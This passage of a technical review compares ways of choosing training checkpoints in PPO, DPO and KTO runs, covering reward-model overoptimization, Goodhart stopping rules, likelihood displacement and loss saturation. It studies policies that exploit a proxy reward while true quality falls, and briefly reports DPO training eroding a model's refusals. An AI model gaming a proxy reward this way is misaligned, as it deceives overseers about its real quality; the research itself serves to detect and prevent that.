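Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have since worked on that missing trend. They first show why $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ is a natural unit. If gold rewards under the initial policy are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, a policy at a KL of $K$ can gain at most

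$$\frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

for every positive $t$. The choice of $t$ that makes this smallest gives a limit of $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. At 20 nats the limit is 6.3 standard deviations, well above the 1.8 of the worked example, where the policy has only an imperfect proxy to follow.

The amount of data also limits the achievable gain. A dataset of $M$ comparisons covers at most $2M$ different responses, and the best of that many random draws is only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log 2M}$ above average. The achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, so Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL budget that grows with $\log M$. Leaving constants aside, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons would justify only 25% more KL and produce a gain about 12% larger.

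They tested the part about data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward and $\log M$ explained 99.0%, a difference that was not significant. The slow growth is therefore better established than the exact formula. The experiments used best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled responses, not PPO training, so they don't give a KL limit for a PPO run.

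Gao and colleagues ran PPO with several KL penalty strengths, using a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. Surprisingly, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had drifted, regardless of the penalty. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a lower KL, much like stopping an unpenalised run there. It also raised the proxy reward at a given KL, but didn't measurably improve the gold reward. Two runs with different penalties can therefore have equally good checkpoints at 20 nats even though one logs a higher proxy reward, so it would be a mistake to choose between them on that basis.

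If this result held everywhere, one lightly penalised run with frequent checkpoints could replace a series of runs with different penalties. Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used default PPO settings. PPO's clipping also slows drift indirectly, and they could not explain why it seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty. A developer using other settings should expect the penalty to matter until a comparison shows otherwise.

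### Retraining the reward model

If the trouble comes from text unlike the reward model's training data, an obvious remedy is to collect preferences on the policy's new responses, retrain the reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. They assumed that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round and that distances add up, so that $k$ rounds covering a total distance $d$ give

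$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k)$$

Under these assumptions, each round that stops at its own peak adds as much gold reward as the first. With the illustrative values, four rounds would raise the gold reward by 7.2, compared with 1.8 for one round.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of PPO on a policy with 410 million parameters, using proxy reward models with 70 or 160 million and a gold reward model with 7 billion. Most configurations used eight random seeds. The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed with each round, but for most methods the improvement faded after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four. In the first round, the average gold score fell below zero once KL passed about 200 nats. In the fourth, it stayed positive at high KL when they restarted the policy from the SFT model each round,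 whichever way they combined the preference data.

The best method trained each new reward model on the preference data from all rounds and restarted the policy from the SFT model each time. Continuing from the previous round's final policy worked worst. Those policies had overoptimised early and lost entropy, and their mean gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round, even with a new reward model each round. This adds evidence from PPO to the earlier GRPO cases in which a policy did not recover from collapse.

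However, this is not a clean test of the prediction, which is about policies that continue from one round to the next. Wolf and colleagues trained for 6,000 steps in every round without stopping at the peak. A developer who starts the next round from a checkpoint before the peak might do much better than one who starts from the last checkpoint, and Wolf and colleagues stress early stopping for anyone who does not restart from SFT. The reward model changes between rounds, so the KL limit and reward scores from one round do not apply to the next.

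### Stopping when the proxy gains slow down

A stopping rule that needs only the proxy would avoid the cost of gold scores. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derived one and proved that it works, under conditions that small artificial environments can satisfy. (Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target.)

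"Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning" describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, counting later steps less. The total reward is then a weighted sum of these frequencies, so every reward function corresponds to a direction in the space of possible frequencies, and the angle between two directions shows how much two reward functions disagree. The frequencies that a policy can achieve form a solid with flat faces. Training moves the policy's frequencies in the direction of the proxy reward until they reach a face, and then along that face. If the direction along the face is more than 90 degrees from the direction of the true reward, the true reward falls while the proxy still rises.

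The developer supplies an angle $\theta$, the largest disagreement between proxy and true reward that seems possible. Training stops at the first policy $\pi_i$ for which

$$\frac{J(\pi_{i+1}) - J(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1} - \eta_i \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R \rVert$$

where $J$ is the expected proxy reward, $\eta$ the list of frequencies, and $R$ the proxy reward function after removing the part that no policy can affect. The left side is the proxy reward gained per unit of movement, and $\lVert R \rVert$ is the most that any movement could gain per unit. With $\theta$ at 30 degrees, $\sin\theta$ is 0.5, so training stops once the gains fall below half the maximum rate. At that rate, the policy is moving at 60 degrees to the proxy. A true reward 30 degrees off on the far side would be at 90 degrees to the movement, and any further turn could make it fall.

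Karwowski and colleagues prove that the true reward never falls before this point if $\theta$ is an upper limit on the angle. If the gains per unit of movement also diminish steadily, the rule picks the policy with the best worst case in the whole sequence. If they don't, the stopping point is just less good, but if $\theta$ is too small, the guarantee no longer holds.

In their experiments, which covered about 30,000 combinations of grid worlds, random environments and reward functions, the true reward peaked and then dropped in 19.3% of cases, so full training would have done no harm in about four out of five. The rule prevented every drop, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment, because it stops training as soon as the reward might fall under any reward function within the angle. That is a large loss when a developer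 could discard a model's overoptimised checkpoints after a few comparisons, though it may be acceptable where a drop would be dangerous.

None of these environments involved a language model, and applying the rule to one would be difficult. The "situations" would be all possible beginnings of a text, and nobody knows the angle $\theta$ for a learned reward model. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the frequencies from samples and the angle from expert judgements, but they don't try either on a large model. A rough equivalent for a PPO log would be to stop when the reward gained per unit of $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ drops, but the nearly straight proxy curves in Gao and colleagues' experiments suggest that this drop might never come.

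### Averaging reward over uncertain samples

*Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* also works from the training log, but it changes which rewards count. Its argument is that average reward includes many easy questions that every checkpoint gets right, so performance on the hard ones should say more about how well a checkpoint will do elsewhere. The score of a checkpoint comes from four steps:

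1. Take all the questions from the last 100 training steps before the checkpoint.
2. For each question, measure the policy's uncertainty as $-\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \log p(y_t)$, the average negative log-probability per token, and average it over the eight sampled answers.
3. Keep the most uncertain few per cent of the questions (3%, 8% or 10% in the runs on one training set, depending on the model).
4. Average the rewards of the answers to those questions.

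The experiments used GRPO on maths problems with automatically checked answers, so they bear on PPO with a learned reward model only indirectly. They covered three models of between 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, three training sets and three seeds, with ten checkpoints per run. Each selection rule picked a checkpoint, and four maths benchmarks measured its accuracy, which gives 36 comparisons with each rival rule:

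| Rival rule | Uncertainty rule higher | Equal | Uncertainty rule lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average training reward | 27 | 7 | 2 |
| Highest reward on a validation set | 28 | 2 | 6 |
| Last checkpoint | 24 | 2 | 10 |
| Highest average over the best-rewarded samples | 25 | 3 | 8 |

The uncertainty rule looks good against each rival separately, but most of its gains are small compared with the spread between seeds. Of its 28 gains over the validation rule, 11 are larger than the bigger of the two standard deviations. This is a lenient test, because with three seeds a gain of one standard deviation is only about 1.2 standard errors of the difference. Against the best of the four rivals in each comparison, the rule scored higher 15 times, equal 6 times and lower 15 times, and only five or six of the 15 gains exceeded the spread. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the rule, because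 the best of four noisy scores is likely to be inflated by chance.

The 36 comparisons are also far from independent, since each chosen checkpoint appears in four of them. Some of the largest gains are on AMC 2023, which has at most 50 questions, so one more correct answer adds at least two points.

The percentage in step 3 is another problem because the experimenters tuned it separately for each model and training set, choosing the value that gave the highest accuracy on MATH-500, one of the four benchmarks. Different percentages can lead to different checkpoints, so the uncertainty rule's checkpoints were selected partly by benchmark accuracy, an advantage the validation rule did not have. Without MATH-500, the uncertainty rule still beats the validation rule in 21 of 27 comparisons, so the tuning doesn't explain its whole lead, but a checkpoint that does well on one maths benchmark probably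 does well on the others. A developer who wants to avoid validation altogether would have to rely on the recommended defaults of 3% for weaker models and 10% for stronger ones.

With eight questions per training step, 3% of a 100-step window is only 24 questions. The rewards also come from the policies of the preceding 100 steps, not from the saved checkpoint, so a sudden change just before the save would hardly show in them.

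The rule has a more basic weakness in PPO runs with a learned reward model, which can give a high score to a bad answer. Averaging over the policy's most uncertain responses does not correct this. When a program checks a maths answer, a high reward on a hard question usually means that the answer is right. The method could still help to choose between checkpoints from early in a PPO run, where proxy and gold reward rise together, but nobody has yet tested it there.

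## Reward margins, accuracy and loss in DPO runs

A DPO log normally shows a falling loss, a widening reward margin and a high accuracy, and all three can keep improving after the model has started to get worse. In an offline run, they are computed on stored responses, not on what the policy now writes. The average implicit reward of the preferred responses is somewhat more informative, but its meaning depends on the reference model and the data.

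### One pair worked by hand

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and the reference model gives the preferred response a log-probability of −120 and the rejected response −125. At a later checkpoint, the policy gives them −130 and −160. Their implicit rewards are

$$\hat r(y_w) = 0.1\,(-130+120) = -1.0, \qquad \hat r(y_l) = 0.1\,(-160+125) = -3.5$$

so the margin is 2.5 and the loss is $-\log\sigma(2.5)$, or about 0.08, down from 0.69 at the start of training. The pair counts as correct. But the preferred response is now about 22,000 times less likely than it was under the reference model.

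Another checkpoint gives the two responses log-probabilities of −115 and −140. The preferred response has become about 150 times more likely, but the margin is only 2.0 and the loss is higher, at 0.13. Ranking by margin or loss would therefore favor the checkpoint that made the preferred response less likely.

This can happen because the DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two implicit rewards. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) explains that the loss does not directly constrain how likely either response is, or where the lost probability goes. Probabilities add up to one, so whatever the two stored responses lose goes to other responses, which may be better or worse.

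*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports measurements for GPT-2 Medium, trained on 100 pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues. Between epoch 1 and epoch 1,000, the average log-probability of the preferred responses fell from −247 to −308, and that of the rejected ones fell from −259 to −437. The margin rose throughout as the gap between them grew from 12 to 129 nats. A thousand epochs is far more than anyone would use in practice, but the average for the preferred responses had already fallen by 33 nats by epoch 100.

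The three metrics can also rank checkpoints differently. Suppose one checkpoint has a margin of 0.5 on each of two pairs, and a later one has margins of 3 and −0.1. The larger margin on the first pair, which the policy already ranked correctly, raises the average margin from 0.5 to 1.45 and lowers the average loss from 0.47 to 0.40. But accuracy drops from 100% to 50% because the later checkpoint ranks the second pair incorrectly.

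Margins from runs with different $\beta$ aren't comparable either. A margin of 2.5 means that the log-probability gap has grown by 25 nats if $\beta$ is 0.1, but by only 5 nats if $\beta$ is 0.5. It also helps to check which logged values include $\beta$. In one row of results in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), which used a length-normalised form of DPO with $\beta = 0.5$, the preferred reward is −0.044, the rejected reward is −2.087 and the margin is 1.021. The margin is half the difference between the two rewards, so only the margin includes $\beta$.

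The number format can also change how margins compare. The same experiments measured margins on 98 held-out pairs, which covered style and calling software tools. At the last two checkpoints, the style pairs had a larger margin than the tool-calling pairs in a 4-bit format but a smaller one in a 16-bit format, for all eight seeds. Developers who compare margins should at least compute them all in the precision of the model they will release.

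### Accuracy and loss compared with win rate

The most thorough test of these metrics is the 2024 study by Rafailov and colleagues. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of summaries from TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts. Each model went through SFT on TL;DR and then one pass of DPO, IPO or SLiC with one of seven values of $\beta$, for a total of 63 combinations.

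The three methods apply different losses to the margin $m$. DPO minimises $-\log\sigma(m)$, IPO minimises $(m-1)^2$, and SLiC minimises $\max(0, 1-m)$. The DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows, but more and more slowly. The SLiC loss is zero once the margin reaches 1, and the IPO loss rises again above 1.

Rafailov and colleagues measured quality by having the policies summarise 256 held-out posts and using GPT-4 Turbo to compare the results with the dataset's human-written summaries. As KL divergence grew, win rates rose and then fell for all three methods. Gao and colleagues' formula for gold reward fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ fitted about as well as the formula, so this isn't strong support for that particular formula. The 1-billion-parameter model drifted furthest and showed overoptimization almost at once.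 IPO controlled the drift best, and with the 6.9-billion-parameter model it showed little or no overoptimization.

Runs with loose KL constraints peaked early, at about 25% of the epoch. This is roughly step 180 of 720, only 30 steps after the learning rate warmup ended. Someone who saved a checkpoint only at the end of the epoch would have missed the peak. Its exact position is uncertain because Rafailov and colleagues evaluated only four intermediate checkpoints per run, and a win rate from 256 prompts has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Many runs show the same pattern, which is more convincing than any single peak.

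Neither accuracy nor loss would have found these peaks. For DPO and SLiC, the accuracy of the implicit reward had little or no correlation with win rate. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. The correlation disappeared within each model size, so it wouldn't help choose between checkpoints from one run, which are all the same size. Loss was no better correlated with win rate, but that comparison pools runs with different $\beta$, which changes the scale of the loss, so it doesn't rule out a useful relationship within a single run.

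Theory also gives reasons to expect a poor match between DPO loss and win rate. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) shows that a policy can reach a lower DPO loss without a higher win rate, and even without getting closer to the reference model. The paper uses this to explain why developers were already stopping after about one epoch, well before any sign of overfitting, and choosing checkpoints directly by win rate.

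Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the dataset covering few of the possible responses. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the data contain one comparison in favour of A over B and one in favour of B over A. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, the loss is lowest whenever the policy does too. A policy that almost always writes C, which nobody has rated, therefore has the same loss as one that splits its probability evenly between A and B, as long as it keeps A and B equally likely.

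They also tested this in a small artificial environment with a single preference pair. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data. Repeated DPO runs gave noisy and differing results, as expected if the loss has many equally good solutions.

### Results on newer models

Later experiments also find peaks before the end of training, though the timing varies. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) tested summarisation again, using a gold reward model as judge and three random seeds. Standard methods did best after 30–40% of the data and then got worse as KL increased. Rafailov and colleagues had found the same rise and fall across KL levels with Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic's dialogue data.

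*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) measured win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2, a set of general instructions. For every base model, the DPO win rate rose for the first few epochs and then dropped considerably. The checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss was suboptimal. This result addresses a question the earlier loss comparison left open, because it uses loss only to rank checkpoints from the same run.

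The peak therefore comes much later than a quarter of an epoch in some setups, and a developer can't use the TL;DR runs to choose a stopping point. It is safer to save several checkpoints within the first epoch and then at regular intervals.

Some recent projects no longer rely on the DPO log to choose a checkpoint. *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026) saved DPO checkpoints every 50 steps and chose between them by accuracy on a development set of tasks. Its evidence against using evaluation loss seems to come from supervised runs. The loss was lowest near step 600 in three runs, but two of them were most accurate at step 1,396. Those best steps are approximate because each run had only four evaluated checkpoints.

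The last checkpoint can still be good when the margin has risen. *Thomson* (2026) describes two DPO stages that prepared a model for reinforcement learning. Accuracy and margin both increased, and the final checkpoint did better than the starting model on held-out tasks. The developers measured this with reward@k, the expected best reward among $k$ attempts, because a model can improve on average while losing its ability to find rarer, better solutions. They compared the final checkpoint only with the starting model, so an intermediate checkpoint might have been better still.

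In on-policy DPO, the logged metrics are computed on the model's current output, which is why Cha and Cho could use the peak margin to select a checkpoint. But the preference labels are only as reliable as the judge that supplies them. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports on-policy DPO runs on several models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. When a weak DeBERTa reward model supplied the labels, win rates against the SFT model often exceeded 90%, as scored by that same reward model, while accuracy on standard benchmarks could fall by more than 10 points.

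For Gemma 2B with randomly chosen pairs, the average benchmark change was −12.35 points, with a standard deviation of 14.08 between seeds, because some seeds collapsed and others hardly changed. These models are all small, but the result is a good reason to run a few capability benchmarks on any DPO checkpoint before release.

### Growth in response length

DPO responses tend to get longer during training, and they can keep getting longer after the win rate has stopped improving. This is partly because the implicit reward is a sum over tokens. If a policy raises the log-probability of every token by 0.05 nats, a 200-token response gains 10 nats and a 50-token response gains only 2.5. When the preferred responses in the data are usually longer, this widens the margin without improving the content.

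Rafailov and colleagues sampled responses to held-out prompts from each policy and measured how much of the variation in implicit reward could be explained by length alone. Length explained much more in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the larger ones. It also explained more under tight KL constraints, which suggests that a policy with little room to change relies on simple features first. A policy with low KL may therefore still rely on length.

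A length penalty changed the relationship between KL and win rate for the 2.8-billion-parameter model, but overoptimization remained and may have worsened. Under tight KL constraints, the model trained with the penalty did worse than the standard one. Normal response length is therefore not evidence that a checkpoint is good. Many judges also prefer longer answers, so a rising win rate is weak evidence of improvement when length is rising too.

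### When the preferred response becomes less likely

Researchers call the fall in the worked example likelihood displacement. It is common enough that *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven works on DPO's tendency to push the probabilities of both responses towards zero. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes the displacement to the implicit reward not being normalised, and adds a term that conserves the total probability of each pair.

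*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) describes a finding by Razin and others about Gemma-2B-it, which initially refused to explain how a terrorist organisation could infiltrate a government agency. DPO training could make it comply by moving probability away from refusals. The margin would not reveal this if one kind of refusal stayed more likely than another.

Rafailov and colleagues agree that the likelihoods fall, but they don't think a fall is necessarily a fault. In their setup, the reference model has already learned from the preferred responses through SFT, so those responses should resemble its own samples. The average log-probability ratio is then approximately

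$$\mathbb{E}_{y_w}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}\right] \approx -\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

A KL divergence is never negative, so this average starts at zero and can't rise above it. If the approximation holds, any policy that differs from the reference model, including a better one, will have a negative preferred reward.

They checked this by plotting win rate against how far the probability of the preferred responses fell on held-out data. In these runs, win rate rose at first as the probability fell, then declined once the fall passed a certain point.

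### A study that favours positive preferred rewards

Tang (2026), in *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, reached a stricter conclusion. Tang trained Qwen3.5-9B as a customer-service agent on tau2-bench, a benchmark of 375 tasks in which the agent talks to a simulated user and calls software tools. Tang looked for points where the agent acted differently in a successful and a failed attempt at the same task. This gave 161 pairs, with the action from the successful attempt as the preferred response and the action from the failed attempt as the rejected one.

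Of 16 DPO configurations, Tang gives training metrics for three:

| Configuration | $\beta$ | Steps | Preferred reward | Margin | Accuracy | Result on tau2-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2#4 | 0.20 | 100 | +0.03 | 2.83 | 93% | Best of the 16 |
| R2#5 | 0.20 | 150 | −0.28 | 3.93 | 91% | Banking score fell to 0.01 |
| R2#6 | 0.15 | 150 | −1.16 | 5.05 | 94% | Severe losses in airline and retail tasks |

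Ranking by margin would put R2#6 first and the best configuration last. Accuracy barely separates them, because one percentage point is fewer than two of the 161 pairs. Tang concludes that a positive preferred reward was the most useful selection signal across all 16 configurations.

R2#4 and R2#5 are the most direct comparison because they differ only in the number of steps, whereas R2#6 also used a higher learning rate. The fall in the banking score is small in absolute terms, since R2#4 scored only 0.072, or about 7 of 97 tasks. Tang tested one model, trained and evaluated it on the same set of tasks, and reported no error bars. Without metrics for the other 13 configurations, nobody else can check how well the sign of the reward separated good configurations from bad ones.

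### Do the data and reference model explain the conflict?

The preferred responses probably explain much of the difference. In the TL;DR runs, the preferred summaries were typical of what the SFT model had learned to write. In Tang's runs, the preferred actions came from the agent's own successful attempts, which were only part of its behaviour. A policy can make its successes more likely by making its failures less likely, so the preferred reward can be positive.

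For example, suppose the reference model succeeds 40% of the time and training raises this to 60% without changing anything else. The log-probability ratio is +0.41 for successful responses and −0.41 for failed ones. Its average over everything the reference model writes is −0.08, which is negative, as the KL argument requires. Rafailov and colleagues' average is close to this overall figure, while Tang's covers only the successes. The same improvement could therefore appear as a negative reward in one training log and a positive reward in the other.

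The type of response matters too. A Reddit post has many good summaries, so if one becomes less likely, the policy can still produce another that is just as good. An agent often has to make one particular tool call, and if that call becomes less likely, the replacement is more likely to be wrong. The training schedules also differed greatly. Rafailov and colleagues made one pass over 92,000 pairs, while Tang's model trained for 100 steps at eight pairs per step and went through its data about five times, which makes overfitting more likely.

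Similarity between the responses in a pair could be another factor. Razin and others found that displacement is worse when the model represents the preferred and rejected responses similarly. Filtering out such pairs reduced displacement more than adding an SFT term to the loss did. Tang's procedure removed some near-identical actions, but neither experiment isolates how similarity affects the choice of checkpoint.

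The results conflict less than the conclusions, since both experiments associate a large fall with harm. The conclusions differ on small falls. Tang's published figures include nothing between +0.03 and −0.28, so they don't show that zero is the right threshold. Settling this would require training on the same pairs starting from two reference models, one with SFT on the preferred responses and one without.

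A positive preferred reward also may not last. *ACPO* (2026) shows that in models that handle both images and text, the preferred reward rose early under standard DPO, then fell markedly after step 1,000. Until there is better evidence, a developer whose reference model has had SFT on the preferred responses should expect a modest fall. In other runs, a sustained fall is a reason to test earlier checkpoints, but not to reject later ones automatically.

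### Earlier and final checkpoints in GroupDPO

The largest difference between an earlier and a final checkpoint comes from a variant of DPO that trains on several responses per prompt. In *GroupDPO*, Leng, Si and colleagues (2026) trained the SFT version of Olmo 3 7B with eight preferred and eight rejected responses to each prompt. A reward model ranked the responses, which came from 16 other models. Leng and colleagues tested maths performance every 100 steps, and their appendix gives results for the checkpoint with the best maths score and for the last one, step 1,139.

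In one setting, the average over six maths benchmarks rises from 32.0 for the starting model to 38.2 at step 200, then falls to 0.0 at step 1,139. The average over nine other benchmarks also falls between steps 200 and 1,139, from 44.9 to 3.5.

That setting used the Margin objective, which applies the DPO loss to the difference between the average implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected groups. It also left out the negative log-likelihood (NLL) term that Leng and colleagues normally add to the loss, $-\frac{1}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$. This term directly penalises the policy when a preferred response becomes less likely. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), the developers of Meta's Llama models added a similar term to DPO for the same purpose.

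The table below gives the maths average at step 1,139, with the change since the earlier checkpoint in brackets. Where there are no brackets, Leng and colleagues list only the last step.

| Objective | No NLL, $\beta=2$ | NLL, $\beta=2$ | NLL, $\beta=5$ | NLL, $\beta=10$ | NLL, $\beta=15$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.0 (−38.2) | 46.5 (−4.1) | 47.2 (−3.5) | 50.4 (−0.8) | 49.6 (−1.5) |
| MPO | 0.1 (−41.3) | 51.6 (no change) | 52.0 (−0.3) | 47.7 (−0.7) | 42.9 (−1.3) |
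| All-Pairs | 3.1 (−39.5) | 52.2 | 50.1 (−1.4) | 45.7 | 40.7 (−1.6) |
| Softmax | 2.1 (−40.8) | 51.5 (−1.1) | 48.7 (−0.7) | 41.2 (−1.0) | 38.5 (−0.6) |
| DPO with single pairs | 42.8 (−1.0) | 46.3 (−0.2) | 44.4 (−0.1) | 40.5 | 37.7 (−1.1) |

The first four objectives compare groups in different ways, but all of them collapsed without the NLL term. With the term, the largest gap was 4.1 points. Leng and colleagues also found that the preferred reward fell sharply for all four objectives without the term, and that adding it largely prevented the fall. This fits the explanation above, because the Olmo model had not learned from these preferred responses beforehand.

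Ordinary single-pair DPO lost only one point without the NLL term, so the collapse of the group methods is weak evidence about how a standard DPO run would behave on this model. But on the smaller Gemma 3 4B, single-pair DPO without the term ended at 10.8, down from the starting model's 19.5.

The effect of $\beta$ is less consistent. For the Margin objective, the gap shrinks from 4.1 points at $\beta = 2$ to 0.8 at 10, then grows to 1.5 at 15. For MPO, the gap grows steadily with $\beta$, from 0.0 to 1.3. Leng and colleagues ran the version without NLL only at $\beta = 2$, so it is unclear whether a higher $\beta$ would have prevented the collapse. These $\beta$ values look much larger than the usual 0.1 because the loss divides each log-probability by the response's length. For a 200-token response, a $\beta$ of 2 to 15 corresponds to 0.01 to 0.075 in ordinary DPO.

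Small gaps in the table deserve little weight because the earlier checkpoint was chosen for its maths score, which was the best of the run. On the nine other benchmarks, which were not used in that choice, the Margin runs with NLL lost 0.7 points at $\beta = 2$ and 0.3 at 5, gained 0.3 at 10 and did not change at 15. The choice of checkpoint made a very large difference for the run without NLL, but it could not make up for the missing term. Its best checkpoint scored 38.2 on maths, while the run with NLL at the same $\beta$ scored 46.5 at its last step.

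## Reward signals in KTO runs

A KTO log looks much like a DPO log, and in an offline run it has the same main weakness, because the rewards are computed on stored responses rather than on what the policy currently generates. It is also harder to interpret, because an example can lose most of its influence on training long before the run ends, and because the desirable and undesirable responses often answer different prompts, which makes the margin between their rewards ambiguous.

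### The value function and its reference point

KTO compares a response's implicit reward, $r_\theta$, with a reference point, $z_0$. A desirable response has value $\lambda_D\,\sigma(\beta(r_\theta - z_0))$, and an undesirable one has value $\lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta))$. The loss for each response is its weight, $\lambda_D$ or $\lambda_U$, minus its value. The loss therefore falls as the implicit reward of a desirable response rises above $z_0$ or that of an undesirable response falls below it. Both weights are 1 by default, and $\beta$ is usually 0.1.

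In Kahneman and Tversky's original formula for gambles, a loss typically weighs 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. Ethayarajh and colleagues generally got the best results from KTO by instead giving desirable examples slightly more total weight than undesirable ones. They recommend choosing the weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ so that $\lambda_D n_D$ is between 1 and 1.5 times $\lambda_U n_U$, where $n_D$ and $n_U$ are the numbers of desirable and undesirable examples.

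The reference point stands for the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. If the policy makes desirable responses more likely only by a crude change that also increases its overall drift, $z_0$ rises along with $r_\theta$ and the value hardly changes. Measuring the divergence properly would mean sampling from the policy throughout training, which is slow. KTO instead shifts the responses in each batch by one place, so that prompt 1 goes with response 2, prompt 2 with response 3, and the last prompt with response 1. For a batch of $m$ examples, the estimate is

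$$\hat z_0 = \max\!\Big(0,\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i+1} \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i+1} \mid x_i)}\Big), \qquad y_{m+1} = y_1$$

The matching responses would be a poor choice here because many are in the dataset as especially good or bad answers and have unusually large positive or negative rewards.

An average over a few mismatched pairs is noisy. If their log-probability ratios have a standard deviation of 20 nats, the average has a standard error of 10 nats with 4 examples and 3.5 nats with 32. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, an error of 10 nats changes the value of a desirable response from 0.50 to 0.27 or 0.73. Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer* page recommends at least 4 examples per step and warns that combining several small batches into a large effective batch does not fix a poor estimate. The estimate is still useful, since scores fell by 4.0 points on GSM8K, a set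 of school maths problems, and 3.6 on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, when Ethayarajh and colleagues fixed $z_0$ at zero.

The "kl" value that Hugging Face's KTO trainer logs is different from the KL divergence that PPO logs. The trainer estimates it from stored responses paired with the wrong prompts, and it can't go below zero. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that the estimate quickly approaches zero if the reference model has already had SFT on the desirable responses, and that it may then be too low. A value of zero therefore doesn't show that the policy hasn't drifted from the reference model, and a KL limit from a PPO run doesn't apply. To measure drift, a developer has to sample responses from the checkpoint.

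### Why a KTO curve flattens

The effect of one example on the weights is proportional to

$$\lambda_y\,\beta\,\sigma(\beta z)\big(1-\sigma(\beta z)\big), \qquad z = r_\theta - z_0$$

The part after $\beta$ is a slope factor. It is largest when the implicit reward equals the reference point and shrinks as the reward moves above or below that point. The table compares it with the corresponding factor in DPO, $1 - \sigma(\beta z)$, where $z$ is the gap between the preferred and the rejected response. Both columns use a $\beta$ of 0.1.

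| $z$ (nats) | KTO slope factor | DPO slope factor |
|---|---|---|
| −40 | 0.018 | 0.982 |
| −20 | 0.105 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 20 | 0.105 | 0.119 |
| 40 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

DPO and KTO both give little weight to examples that the policy already gets right, but only KTO also gives little weight to those it gets badly wrong. With $\beta = 0.1$, a desirable response 40 nats below the reference point has about 7% of the influence it would have at the reference point. This helps if the response is mislabelled, but it also means the policy may never learn from hard examples that are labelled correctly. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a lower $\beta$ and more epochs to reduce this risk.

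A flat KTO loss can therefore mean that few examples still contribute to learning, and it doesn't show whether quality has peaked. Suppose the loss levels off at 0.3 with both weights at 1. Every example might be about 8.5 nats on the correct side of $z_0$, with a slope factor of 0.21 and plenty left to learn. Or 70% of the examples might be far on the correct side and 30% far on the wrong side, with hardly anything left to learn from. A histogram of $r_\theta - z_0$ over the examples would distinguish the two cases.

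Later checkpoints can differ even when the loss is flat. AdamW, the optimiser that Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend, scales each update by the recent size of the gradients, so the weights can keep changing when the gradients are small. The few examples that still contribute to the gradients then determine the direction of the changes.

The saturation point also depends on $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.5$, the slope factor falls to 0.018 only 8 nats from the reference point. For a 400-token response, 8 nats is about a 2% change in each token's probability.

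### When desirable responses become less likely

The average reward of the desirable responses is more informative in KTO than in DPO, because KTO compares each response with $z_0$ rather than with a paired response. In the worked DPO example, one checkpoint changed the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses by −10 and −35 nats, and another changed them by +5 and −15. The first had the lower DPO loss. With $z_0$ at zero and $\beta$ at 0.1, the average KTO loss is 0.38 for the first and 0.28 for the second, so the second is better by KTO's loss even though the first still has the larger margin.

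This protection is limited, because saturation also weakens the gradient that would raise a desirable response's reward after it has fallen far. Ethayarajh and colleagues treat a fall in both average rewards as a sign that the learning rate is too high. Ideally, only the undesirable reward falls. The desirable reward may stay flat even in a good run if the reference model has already had SFT or earlier alignment training, since there is less room for improvement.

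The warning is worth watching for because published advice on learning rates conflicts. The KTO paper suggests starting at $5 \times 10^{-6}$, while Hugging Face's library documentation advises staying below $10^{-6}$ for most models at a $\beta$ of 0.1. A developer who follows the paper could be using a learning rate five times Hugging Face's recommended limit.

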